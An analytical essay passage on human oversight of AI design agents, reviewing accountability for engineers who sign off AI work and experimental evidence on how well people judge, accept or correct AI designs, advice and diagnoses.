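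The society's Board of Ethical Review applied the principle to AI in its Case 24-02. An engineer used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce design documents for groundwater infrastructure and reviewed them only at a high level. The client then found that the documents contained misaligned dimensions and omitted safety features required by local regulations. The board held that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not consider using the tools unethical in itself. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly states in its policy on AI and engineering responsibility that AI cannot be held accountable or replace an engineer's professional judgement.

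Responsible charge gives the reviewer power as well as a duty, because a company that needs an engineer's seal cannot proceed if the engineer refuses to sign. However, many states do not require a license for engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so neither the stent nor the bracket would normally need a seal. In such companies, the employer has to give the reviewer the right to refuse.

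### When the reviewer takes the blame

Suppose a company knows that its design agent makes silent errors. It assigns an engineer to approve every design, allows ten minutes for each, and tells customers that a qualified person checks every part. When a part breaks, the engineer's signature is on the file.

Ben Green criticised rules that permit this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policy documents. He argued that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies require, and that requiring it anyway can make a flawed system look acceptable. He wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In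 her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control.

Sterz and colleagues reply that dismissing oversight altogether would be a mistake. They cite cases in which people caught the errors of automated systems, and research on what helps people do so. Their definition also answers Elish. Moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a reviewer who lacks any of them is not responsible for the outcome. If the company's managers had all three, they are responsible. This is a good argument about who deserves blame, but it will not stop an employer from using the reviewer's signature to blame the reviewer.

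Gaube and colleagues largely accept the criticism, writing that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control. They call for clear roles and ways to measure whether oversight works, but admit that compliance is hard to test.

Both sides reject oversight that exists only on paper. They differ mainly over what to do when nobody knows whether the reviewers are any good. On that question, Green's rule seems right for design agents, because a company can test its reviewers on designs with known faults before relying on them. Such testing is much harder for a government office that has to judge people's future behaviour.

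### A responsibility record for one checkpoint

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* distinguishes between documenting that oversight occurred and showing what it involved for a particular decision. It asks whether an organisation could show, six months later, what the reviewer saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and what else the reviewer knew at the time, none of which a signature and date would record.

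Imagine that the company has agreed to the higher load of 45 newtons for the bracket, and that the agent has thickened the arm to 6.5 mm. The record for the release checkpoint might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to order tooling for bracket version 9 |
| Reviewer | Name, role, and experience with similar parts |
| Power to intervene | The order cannot go out without this approval. Only the head of engineering can overrule a rejection, in writing and with reasons. |
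| Material supplied | Version 3 of the brief, the agent's entry and full trace, run 9 (sag 0.92 mm, limit 1.00 mm), the results of all automatic checks, and the version of the language model |
| Checked by the reviewer | The load in run 9 matches the brief. The bending formula gives 0.81 mm for the arm alone, which leaves a plausible 0.11 mm for the wall plate. |
| Not checked | Whether the screws hold in plasterboard |
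| Time and workload | 40 minutes, third review of the day |
| Decision and reasons | Tooling approved, because the sag is within the limit. No sales until someone has tested the screws. |
| Responsible for other parts | The product manager for the brief, the simulation engineer for the set-up, and the software team for the agent and its checks |
| Reasons to reopen | A change to the load, the material or the screws, or any report of a loose bracket |

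The row on what the reviewer did not check may be the most useful one after an accident. It shows whether the reviewer looked for a fault and missed it or was never asked to look for it, and where the next reviewer should start. But it would be unfair if reviewers could escape responsibility by listing what they skipped, so the company should agree beforehand on what each checkpoint has to cover.

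The head of engineering should fill in the rows on power and on other people's responsibilities before the review begins, to find out whether the purchasing software can still send the order without approval.

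## How well people judge designs made by AI

A reviewer can approve a poor design despite having the right to refuse it, enough time and a complete file. In several experiments, people chose, accepted or corrected the work of an AI system, though only some of these experiments resemble a review of a finished design.

### Choosing among finished drones

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked students at a US university to pick the best of several drones designed by a generative AI system. Of the 156 participants, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking a mechanical engineering course on design. In the brief printed in the paper, a fire department wants to monitor wildfires with a drone that must hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kg of cameras and sensors, climb quickly and stay steady in a cross-wind. The instructions warned that the designs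 might not work in real life and asked participants to use their engineering judgement.

Each participant worked on three problems of this kind, with 2, 8 and 16 candidate drones. For each problem they chose once from interactive 3D pictures, once from performance figures in a table and a chart, and once from both. The figures came from a flight simulator. To define the right answer, the researchers scored every drone on hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost, with equal weights. The table gives the share of answers that picked the highest-scoring drone:

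| Candidates | Pictures only | Numbers only | Both | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% | 6.3% |

(The percentages fit 160 answers better than 156, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

People who saw only pictures did much worse than chance, so the pictures must have led them to particular wrong answers. In the problem with two drones, the better one hovered for 429 seconds and lifted 50 kg, while the worse one hovered for 212 seconds, lifted 27 kg and cost US$187 more. Almost everyone who read the numbers in a table chose the better drone, but 89% of those who saw only pictures chose the worse one, a symmetrical machine with its six propellers level with its body. When participants had both pictures and numbers, 55 of the 155 who had chosen the better drone from the numbers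 switched to the worse one.

The hobbyists and the engineering students showed the same general pattern. With 16 drones, the hobbyists' drop in accuracy from numbers alone to both was not statistically significant (p = 0.057), but with only 29 people, this is weak evidence that there was no drop.

Pictures may reduce accuracy less generally than the table suggests. In all three problems, the highest-scoring drone had an unusual shape, with at least one propeller above or below the level of the body, so anyone who preferred conventional drones was bound to do badly. If the best drone had been plain and symmetrical, the same preference would have raised accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that many people will give up simulated performance for a familiar shape, but not that pictures generally make people worse judges.

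Xu and colleagues also suggest that having many options overwhelms people, since accuracy was lowest with 16. But the problems differed in more than the number of options. With two drones, one was better on every criterion that counted, while choosing among eight involved a trade-off. Of the participants who chose among the eight from the numbers, 24% picked a drone that hovered two seconds longer than the supposed best and cost $372 less, but lifted less than a quarter as much. Some choices counted as errors may therefore reflect disagreement about what matters.

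### What the numbers left out

A formula determined the right answer in this experiment, and participants could read or work out all its inputs from their table. Software can apply such a formula to thousands of drones without a mistake, so a company would pay an engineer mainly to notice what the formula leaves out. The experiment counted choices based on those omitted factors as wrong.

Steadiness in a cross-wind was part of the wildfire brief, for example, but no number in the table measured it. A participant who doubted that a lopsided drone would hold still in a gust was trying to judge something the fire department needed. Other participants wrote that asymmetrical drones would be harder to maintain or manufacture. Xu and colleagues accept that people may have taken useful information from the pictures, but say that bias could explain the choices equally well, and nobody built the drones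 to test whether the participants were right.

The weights in the formula are also debatable. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own mass, so the formula in effect counts lift twice and hover time and cost once each. This matters most in the problem with 16 drones:

| | Highest-scoring drone | Conventional six-propeller drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hover time | 238 seconds | 194 seconds |
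| Own mass | 10.8 kg | 4.7 kg |
| Maximum lift | 241 kg | 154 kg |
| Cost | $1,584 | $806 |
| Chosen from numbers only | 41.3% | 8.8% |
| Chosen from numbers and pictures | 24.4% | 35.6% |

The difference between 154 and 241 kg doesn't matter to someone who needs to lift 10 kg of cameras. The first drone still hovers for longer, but a buyer could reasonably prefer the second at half the price.

The lift figures are doubtful. According to the simulator, the first drone can lift 22 times its own mass and the second 33 times, far more than ordinary propeller drones can. A column that participants did not see lists the first drone's maximum thrust as about 1,001 newtons, enough to hold up roughly 102 kg, and the paper does not explain how this fits with a lift of 241 kg. One participant wrote of the drone with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". That is a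 reasonable doubt for a reviewer to have, but here it led to a lower score.

Numbers alone are therefore a good basis for a decision if the objective is right and the simulation is sound. If either is wrong, a reviewer who sees only numbers tends to repeat the agent's mistake. With the magnesium stent, a reviewer going by a table of strains would have chosen the design that scored 25% better and missed that its crown tips touched when it was fully crimped, which a picture would have shown.

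Xu and colleagues recommend showing people the numbers before the pictures, though they did not test this remedy. One advantage for design review is that a reviewer who changes their mind after seeing the picture can write down why, and someone can then check that reason, for example by simulating the drone in a gust.

### AI advice for design teams

Earlier experiments, several of them from Carnegie Mellon University, predate agents that can carry out a whole design and instead tested AI as an adviser to human designers. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021), teams whose members worked apart designed trusses, frameworks of bars such as those in many bridges, with help from a deep-learning system. The researchers abruptly changed the problem partway through.

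The AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams both before and after. In the high-performing teams, designers with the AI reported less mental demand and had what Zhang and colleagues call an "illusion of success". A plausible explanation is that the advice was better than a weak team's own ideas but worse than a strong team's, and that strong teams followed it anyway because it made the work feel easier.

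Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a short summary of this research, attributes the harm partly to cognitive overload, which is hard to reconcile with the lower mental demand reported in the original paper. The cause matters because an overloaded designer needs less information, while one who has stopped thinking hard needs a reason to start again. The original paper is probably the better guide because it is closer to the data.

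A larger experiment, *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), had more positive results. Teams with AI coordinated, communicated and performed better, and adapted better to disruptions. They also explored more possible designs and spent more effort on handling information. According to the paper, these gains depended on the AIs being "appropriately interfaced" with the team.

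The two results may therefore differ partly because the AI fitted into the work in different ways. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that the context of the AI and the way people interact with it are critical.

The tasks probably differed too. Zhang, Soria Zurita and colleagues, in *Data on the design and operation of drones*, describe related experiments in which teams of six designed and ran a fleet of delivery drones, and half the teams had AI agents. Gyory, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in AI-Assisted Teams During an Interdisciplinary Drone Design Problem*, studied a similar task. When specialists must combine their work, an AI can help by organizing information, even if its design ideas are no better than theirs.

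The difference between the disruptions may matter most. In the truss experiment the problem changed, so advice that had suited the old problem could mislead. In the later drone experiment the disruption changed who worked with whom, which does not make advice about a drone out of date. The researchers seem to take the risk of outdated advice seriously. A subsequent experiment, described by Wevolver, compared teams of five people with teams of three people and two AIs, and halfway through the researchers introduced drastic changes that the AIs could not see. Comparing the 2021 and 2022 results cannot settle which explanation is right, because too many things changed between the two experiments.

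More recent work studies language models rather than specialised advisers. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports a field experiment on product development with 776 professionals. It found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, while human judgement remained valuable for choosing among them. This supports the general arrangement in which an agent proposes and a person selects. But the participants worked on product ideas, whose weaknesses are easier to recognise than a wrong load in a simulation.

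### Accepting or rejecting single steps

In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) analysed 2,000 small truss-design decisions by 100 mechanical engineering students to find out who resists bad advice. In each problem, a student saw a truss and chose one change to improve its strength-to-weight ratio. An AI then suggested a change, which the student could accept or do something else. The student gained five points for a helpful change, lost five for a harmful one, and learned the result at once. The AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half.

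Before they saw the suggestions, the students averaged totals of −36 and −34 points over 20 problems, which corresponds to between six and seven correct choices. Most students would therefore have gained by accepting every suggestion from the good AI and none from the bad one.

With the bad AI, less confident students accepted more suggestions, but skill was almost unrelated to acceptance (a correlation of −0.04). More skilled students still tended to get higher final scores (a correlation of 0.33), presumably because they chose better when they decided for themselves. With the good AI, neither confidence nor skill was significantly related to the final score.

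If this held for design review, a company that chose reviewers for skill alone could not assume that they would reject a faulty agent's suggestions. The evidence is fairly weak. Each group had only 50 students, and nearly all of them found the task hard, so the study provides little evidence about real experts. Students also lost points when they accepted bad advice, which may have lowered their confidence, so the direction of cause is uncertain. However, students who were less confident before the first problem also accepted more of the bad AI's suggestions, which lost points cannot explain.

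Chong and colleagues add that the students seemed to overrate themselves. They compare an average self-confidence of 0.39 to 0.49 with an average competence of 0.17 or 0.18, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The competence figures look like a mistake. A score of −36 on a scale from −100 to 100 converts to 0.32, so the gap is only about half as large as the paper suggests. Also, a student who rates their own ability as "neutral" (0.5) is not predicting that half of their answers will be right.

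The same research group also claims that people blame themselves when an AI advises them badly. Carnegie Mellon's summary describes a vicious cycle in which bad advice lowers people's self-confidence, and they then rely on the bad advice even more. The evidence comes mainly from chess. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that poor advice on chess positions lowered people's self-confidence, which drove their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. In the truss task, the AI's accuracy did not affect self-confidence at first. Self-confidence fell when the accuracy changed without notice, even for students whose AI had just improved.

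In a randomised experiment outside design, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. A design agent that always sounds sure might therefore make its reviewer feel sure without giving them better reasons to be.

The students in the truss experiment learned within seconds whether each decision was right, which made their task easier than real review in one respect. An engineer who approves a weak bracket may find out two years later or never, and so has much less chance to learn when to distrust the agent.

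### Taking the top suggestion

Experienced designers can also defer to an AI, although the best-known example in this literature is an anecdote. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (Ataei, Matejka and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of working with GearFormer, a model that builds a gear train part by part, as a language model builds a sentence word by word. In Explore mode, GearFormer produces many complete gear trains for the user to compare. In Copilot mode, it suggests the next part and the user decides.

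Ten people had ten minutes in each mode to find the cheapest gear train that met given speed and position ranges for a model wind turbine. Two had more than ten years of industrial CAD experience and had designed gear trains before. In Copilot mode, one participant with little knowledge of gears said they would trust the AI and take its top pick. One of the two experienced designers sometimes did the same. When GearFormer gave every position for a part the same probability, he was frustrated that the system didn't indicate which was best, and he did not use his own judgement instead.

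That same designer had rejected other top suggestions because they would make the gear train needlessly complicated, and another participant rejected one as too expensive. The other experienced designer objected that the screen showed no load ratings, and had "zero confidence" that the gears could transmit the necessary torque. The study shows that experienced designers can still defer to the top suggestion, but not how common this is, because it included only two experts and gives no count of how often each accepted that suggestion.

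The percentages on the screen may have encouraged users to defer to GearFormer. They show the probability the model assigns to a certain part coming next, but a user could easily mistake them for the chance that the finished gear train will work.

Three participants found a gear train that met all the requirements in Explore mode, and one did in Copilot mode. Average confidence in the results was 3.5 out of 5 with Explore and 3.1 with Copilot, a difference that is not statistically significant. These ratings are rather high for a task that participants failed in 16 of 20 attempts. Similarly, users of DesignerlyLoop saw a larger improvement in their work than outside experts did. However, ten minutes is very little time, and Ataei and colleagues had deliberately made the task difficult.

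In Explore mode, no participant found a suitable gear train in the first batch, and most then changed the targets they had entered. One noticed that the designs kept overshooting in one direction and asked for a smaller distance to compensate. A reviewer who saw only one design could not have noticed this pattern, which is a good reason to let reviewers see some of an agent's rejected attempts.

### AI-written engineering documents

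Drone and gear designs include numbers that software can check, but systems engineers, who coordinate the specialists on a large project, work mostly with documents that set out what a system must do. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written passages with an expert team's documents for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned military vehicle that US defence instructors use for teaching. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an early version of Claude to write 52 passages each, using three versions of the instructions.

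A text-comparison algorithm rated the similarity between the AI's passages and the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. No people tried to tell the passages apart. All three models scored practically 0 with the first two versions of the instructions and between 0.91 and 0.99 with the third. Topcu and colleagues conclude that carefully prompted AI text can pass for an expert's, at least to an algorithm. But the main change in the third version was a limit on the length of each answer, so the score probably measures length and style more than engineering content.

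People did examine the closest match, Claude's, and found serious faults. Two coders with different backgrounds worked separately, and a third person combined their findings. They describe three kinds of fault:

- fixing detailed requirements when the document should only state needs
- giving numbers without any basis
- adding demands that nobody had made

Claude estimated that one vehicle would cost US$383 million, while the experts' figure was $0.60 million. It then estimated that buying and running the whole fleet would cost $25 million, while the experts' figure was $3.5 billion. Topcu and colleagues worry that such errors are hard to detect because the passages use the right jargon and format. A reviewer who read these two passages together could easily spot the contradiction, since a fleet cannot cost less than one of its vehicles, but a reviewer who approved each passage separately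 could miss it.

Other faults depend on who is judging. When asked for an "environmental" attribute, the experts wrote that the vehicle must comply with environmental law, while Claude wrote that it must work between −20 and 60°C and survive sandstorms. Topcu and colleagues count Claude's answer as a premature requirement, though they accept that it gave the right kind of information under the US defence department's definition. The experts and Claude had interpreted the word differently, as SimuLean's agents and their clients did with "demand has doubled".

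The coders knew that an AI had written the passages and were comparing them with the experts' version to find differences. A working reviewer has no such version. The study therefore shows what kinds of fault careful readers can find in favourable conditions, but not how often ordinary reviewers would miss them. It also tested models that are now several generations old, so its examples are more useful than any estimate based on it of how often current models make such errors.

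### Designers whose work an AI scores

Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese online advertising company where an AI system scores their advertisements. The designers have to use the system, which the paper calls AdScoreAI. It predicts how well an advertisement will perform and gives it a single score. A new advertisement must score higher than the best one currently running for the same client. Designers complete about nine advertisements a day, and normally no other designer checks the work before it goes to the sales department.

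Here the AI reviewed people's designs rather than the other way round, but the case shows how a compulsory score can affect professional judgement. Several designers valued the score because it settled doubts quickly and gave them something to tell clients. Two said that when the sales team asked about a design choice, they could point to the score instead of explaining the choice. One of them also worried that the AI was doing part of the thinking designers should do.

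Ten of the 12 designers disliked spending time on small adjustments to get a design over the threshold. One admitted to using "non-essential strategies" when time was short. This designer had also noticed that almost every finished advertisement beat the existing one on the predicted score, but not all of them beat it in use. This is to be expected even with a fairly good predictor, because when people adjust designs until their scores pass, some will pass only because the prediction is too high. The same can happen when a design agent keeps changing a part until it passes a simulation.

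Some designers still disagreed with the system. One lost all trust in it after a picture of the Earth exploding scored well in a campaign aimed at women. But designers who disagreed had little power, because the company required more changes to any design that scored too low.

Ogawa and colleagues did not measure whether the designers or AdScoreAI judged advertisements better, although the company that built AdScoreAI has the sales and click data to do so. Most of the researchers work for that company, and the designers' manager helped choose which designers took part, so the complaints in the interviews are more convincing than the praise.

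### Which studies test review

The studies differ in whether people judged a complete design and in what counted as a correct judgement:

| Study | What people did | Finished AI work? | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Chose among complete drones | Yes | A formula with equal weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | Designed trusses with AI advice | No | The team's performance |
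| *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* | Designed in teams with AI help | No | The team's performance |
| Chong and colleagues | Accepted or rejected single changes to a truss | No | Whether the change helped |
| Ataei and colleagues, Explore mode | Chose among complete gear trains | Yes | Meeting the stated ranges |
| Ataei and colleagues, Copilot mode | Chose each next part from suggestions | No | Meeting the stated ranges |
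| Topcu and colleagues | Compared AI text with expert text | Yes | The experts' version |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Changed their own designs to suit an AI's score | No | Not measured |

Even the three experiments with finished work did not reproduce a release checkpoint, where a reviewer receives one design, its brief and the agent's records and decides whether to approve it. They also did not mix sound and faulty designs in known proportions, so they cannot show how many faults reviewers would miss or how many good designs they would reject.

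Someone reviewing a single drone would have no conventional design to choose instead, and might accept an odd shape more readily than Xu's participants did. But they would also have no other drones' figures for comparison, so they would need to already know whether 238 seconds of hovering is good and whether an 11 kg drone can really lift 241 kg.

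## Whether adding a person improves the result

A reviewer who doubts that an 11 kg drone can lift 241 kg may save the company from a bad purchase, but may also reject a sound drone because it looks odd. Whether reviews help overall depends on how often each happens and on what the company would have done without a reviewer.

### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers judge people who work with AI against two baselines. Augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with an experiment in which people spotted fake hotel reviews and identified birds in photographs. The table shows the share of correct answers:

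| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

A website that employs people to find fake reviews would gain 14 points by giving them the AI. If it already runs the AI on its own, adding people would lose 4 points, and it would have to pay them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which would explain why adding people helped only in the bird task.

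A company deciding whether to add a reviewer to its design agent needs to know whether the agent does better with the reviewer than without. Evidence of augmentation, which is how much the AI helps the person, does not answer that question. Augmentation is the useful measure when the law or a customer requires an engineer's approval, because the agent then cannot work alone and the company needs to know how much it helps the engineer.

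### What two meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have now given most of this work to AI agents. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that the agents repeat on a schedule as new studies appear.

The agents started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. They then followed citations to and from every paper they accepted, and by 26 October 2026 this had produced 15,495 records. One language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full papers, accepted 420 and copied out the averages, spreads and sample sizes. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English and compare the performance of people using generative AI with that of people working alone. The 420 papers yielded 1,955 effect sizes, because many reported several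 experiments, versions of the AI support or outcomes.

These outcomes included accuracy, speed and ratings of quality. Hedges' g puts them on one scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. If engineers' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means that engineers with AI score 5.3 points higher on average than those without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of engineers with AI score above the average for those without it.

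| People with AI compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

All four results are statistically significant. The 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Hardly any of its studies appear in the new meta-analysis, so the pattern of augmentation without synergy has persisted through a large change in the technology.

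The −0.35 figure rests on much less evidence than the 0.53 figure. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and researchers may be more likely to run that test when they expect the AI to do well. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded eight outliers from the 54 experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20. The baseline is also slightly unfair to the pair because it uses the higher of the two solo scores. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance determines which scores higher, and the higher score will tend to overstate how good either is.

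Results also vary widely around these averages, and in both comparisons more than 90% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The effect depends a lot on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved performance over the people alone (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made performance worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). An overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose, and a company would do better to find out whether its people or the AI are better at the task it has in mind.

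The agents that read the papers can miss some, misunderstand an experiment or copy the wrong number. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 checked 30 more. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong average, spread or sample size. Even when a sample of 30 papers contains no errors, nearly a tenth of all papers could still have them, and different language models may misread the same passage in the same way. The agreement with the 2024 results, which people compiled by hand, is probably better evidence than these checks that the agents got the overall pattern right.

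### Corrections gained and lost

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves the results only if they correct more answers than they spoil. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and showed them advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars shown. Participants corrected the AI in 9.7% of all cases but wrongly overruled it in 20.8%. As a result, 63.9% of their answers were correct, 11 points below the AI.

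In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestions. Going by the paper's counts, they were right 65% of the time alone and 68% with the AI, which was right 78% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people changed 94 of their 203 initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 19 of their 283 wrong answers.

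Adding an expert can make the result worse than the AI's alone, because experts don't always accept its correct suggestions. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Only one of the doctors' 69 correct answers became wrong after they saw the suggestions. But in the 178 cases where the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctors corrected only 85 of their answers.

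These doctors did worse than the AI because they ignored good advice. A company that responds to every mistake by telling its reviewers to trust the agent less could lead them to ignore more good advice.

### Explanations and acceptance

*AutoAnalysis* found greater augmentation in experiments where the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002), whereas the 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. The new finding is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests.

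The used-car experiment is a better test, because Mishra and colleagues decided at random who saw explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The explanations raised overall accuracy by about three points because people agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. There is no sign that people became better at recognising its mistakes (the small drop in the second row could be chance). This may explain why *AutoAnalysis* finds that explanations are associated with better performance while many experiments on reliance find no benefit. The second row matters more for a checkpoint meant to catch an agent's errors, because it shows how well people recognise the AI's mistakes.

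Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They followed its advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Showing the separate verdicts lowered the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Passed checks in a design file could mislead a reviewer in the same way if every check used the same wrong load.

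*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. On that evidence, a link to a simulation run or a one-line bending formula should help a reviewer more than a page arguing that the design should work.

### Confirmation bias in oversight

Giving people time to check does not solve the problem either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that such answers were right most of the time (in fact 75%).

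After doing their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and participants may have grown surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one. Offering 39 of the participants a bonus of US$15 per correct answer did not prevent this rise in confidence. An engineer who confirms that an agent used the right material, dimensions and mesh could similarly become more confident about a load that nobody has checked.

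Participants finished with 73–74% correct, about the same as the AI. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants who had the AI. With only ten people, this comparison is rough. The AI's answers may have replaced participants' own judgement instead of adding to it, though perhaps the same questions were too hard for everyone.

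In a separate experiment with 192 people and an older model, half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This group was more accurate when the AI was wrong, although its overall accuracy was not significantly higher. A design team could similarly have a second agent write the best case for rejecting a design, so that the reviewer sees arguments for both approval and rejection.

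### Judging first and other remedies

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries swayed people's opinions of products more when they came before customers' reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Requiring people to commit to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that interrupt automatic acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped and reports that most types of explanation had no clear effect. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

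When the AI is good, having people judge a case before they see its answer can make the result worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who worked alone first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% is not statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference is significant. Perhaps people who have committed to an answer are reluctant to give it up.

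When doctors worked on a case alone first and then pasted their answers into the system, the transcripts suggested that the AI's analysis also leaned towards those answers, despite instructions to assess the case independently. A team that wants a second opinion from an agent should therefore not show the agent the reviewer's opinion.

People may also put little effort into a first judgement. In the kidney trial, doctors who knew that AI suggestions were coming got 25.4% of cases right at the first attempt, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no AI, possibly because they were saving their effort. Design reviewers could give a more useful first judgement if the task were small and specific, such as writing down the load a bracket should carry before opening the agent's file.

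The evidence for making reviewers answer questions about an agent's plan is weak. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans for writing tasks, some with a planted error such as a missing step. People who answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who considered what would happen if a step changed. But they did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions, and they were less accurate in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Chen and colleagues also found no significant gain in accuracy from reflective questions, but only 18 people received them.

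Paying for correct answers has had mixed results. It did not fix confirmation bias in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), it made people more likely to overrule the AI and improved their accuracy, but AI advice still made them less willing to say they didn't know. Review forms could offer "cannot judge" alongside approval and rejection, so that unsure reviewers do not have to defer to the agent.

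### How far this applies to design review

Most of these experiments do not closely resemble design review. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowdworkers, and nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. But a lack of expertise is unlikely to fully explain the results, since the kidney specialists and other doctors also performed much worse than the AI.

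A more important difference is what the reviewer knows. In a written medical case, the AI can read everything that counts towards the score. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people with AI had outperformed either alone, and concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they knew facts that the model lacked. They expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more. But a model cannot learn from general training that when a particular client says "demand has doubled", they mean an increase already included in the factory model. Someone has to tell it, and all the corrections in MarkovSim concerned intent of this kind.

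This suggests dividing the work instead of having the engineer and the agent answer the same question. For example, the engineer could judge the brief while software checks the simulation against it. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work showed better synergy (p = 0.031), but this result is also exploratory. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three such experiments, and their average gain was not statistically significant. Reviewers may also be poor at supplying intent, and hardly any of these experiments measured how well they do it.

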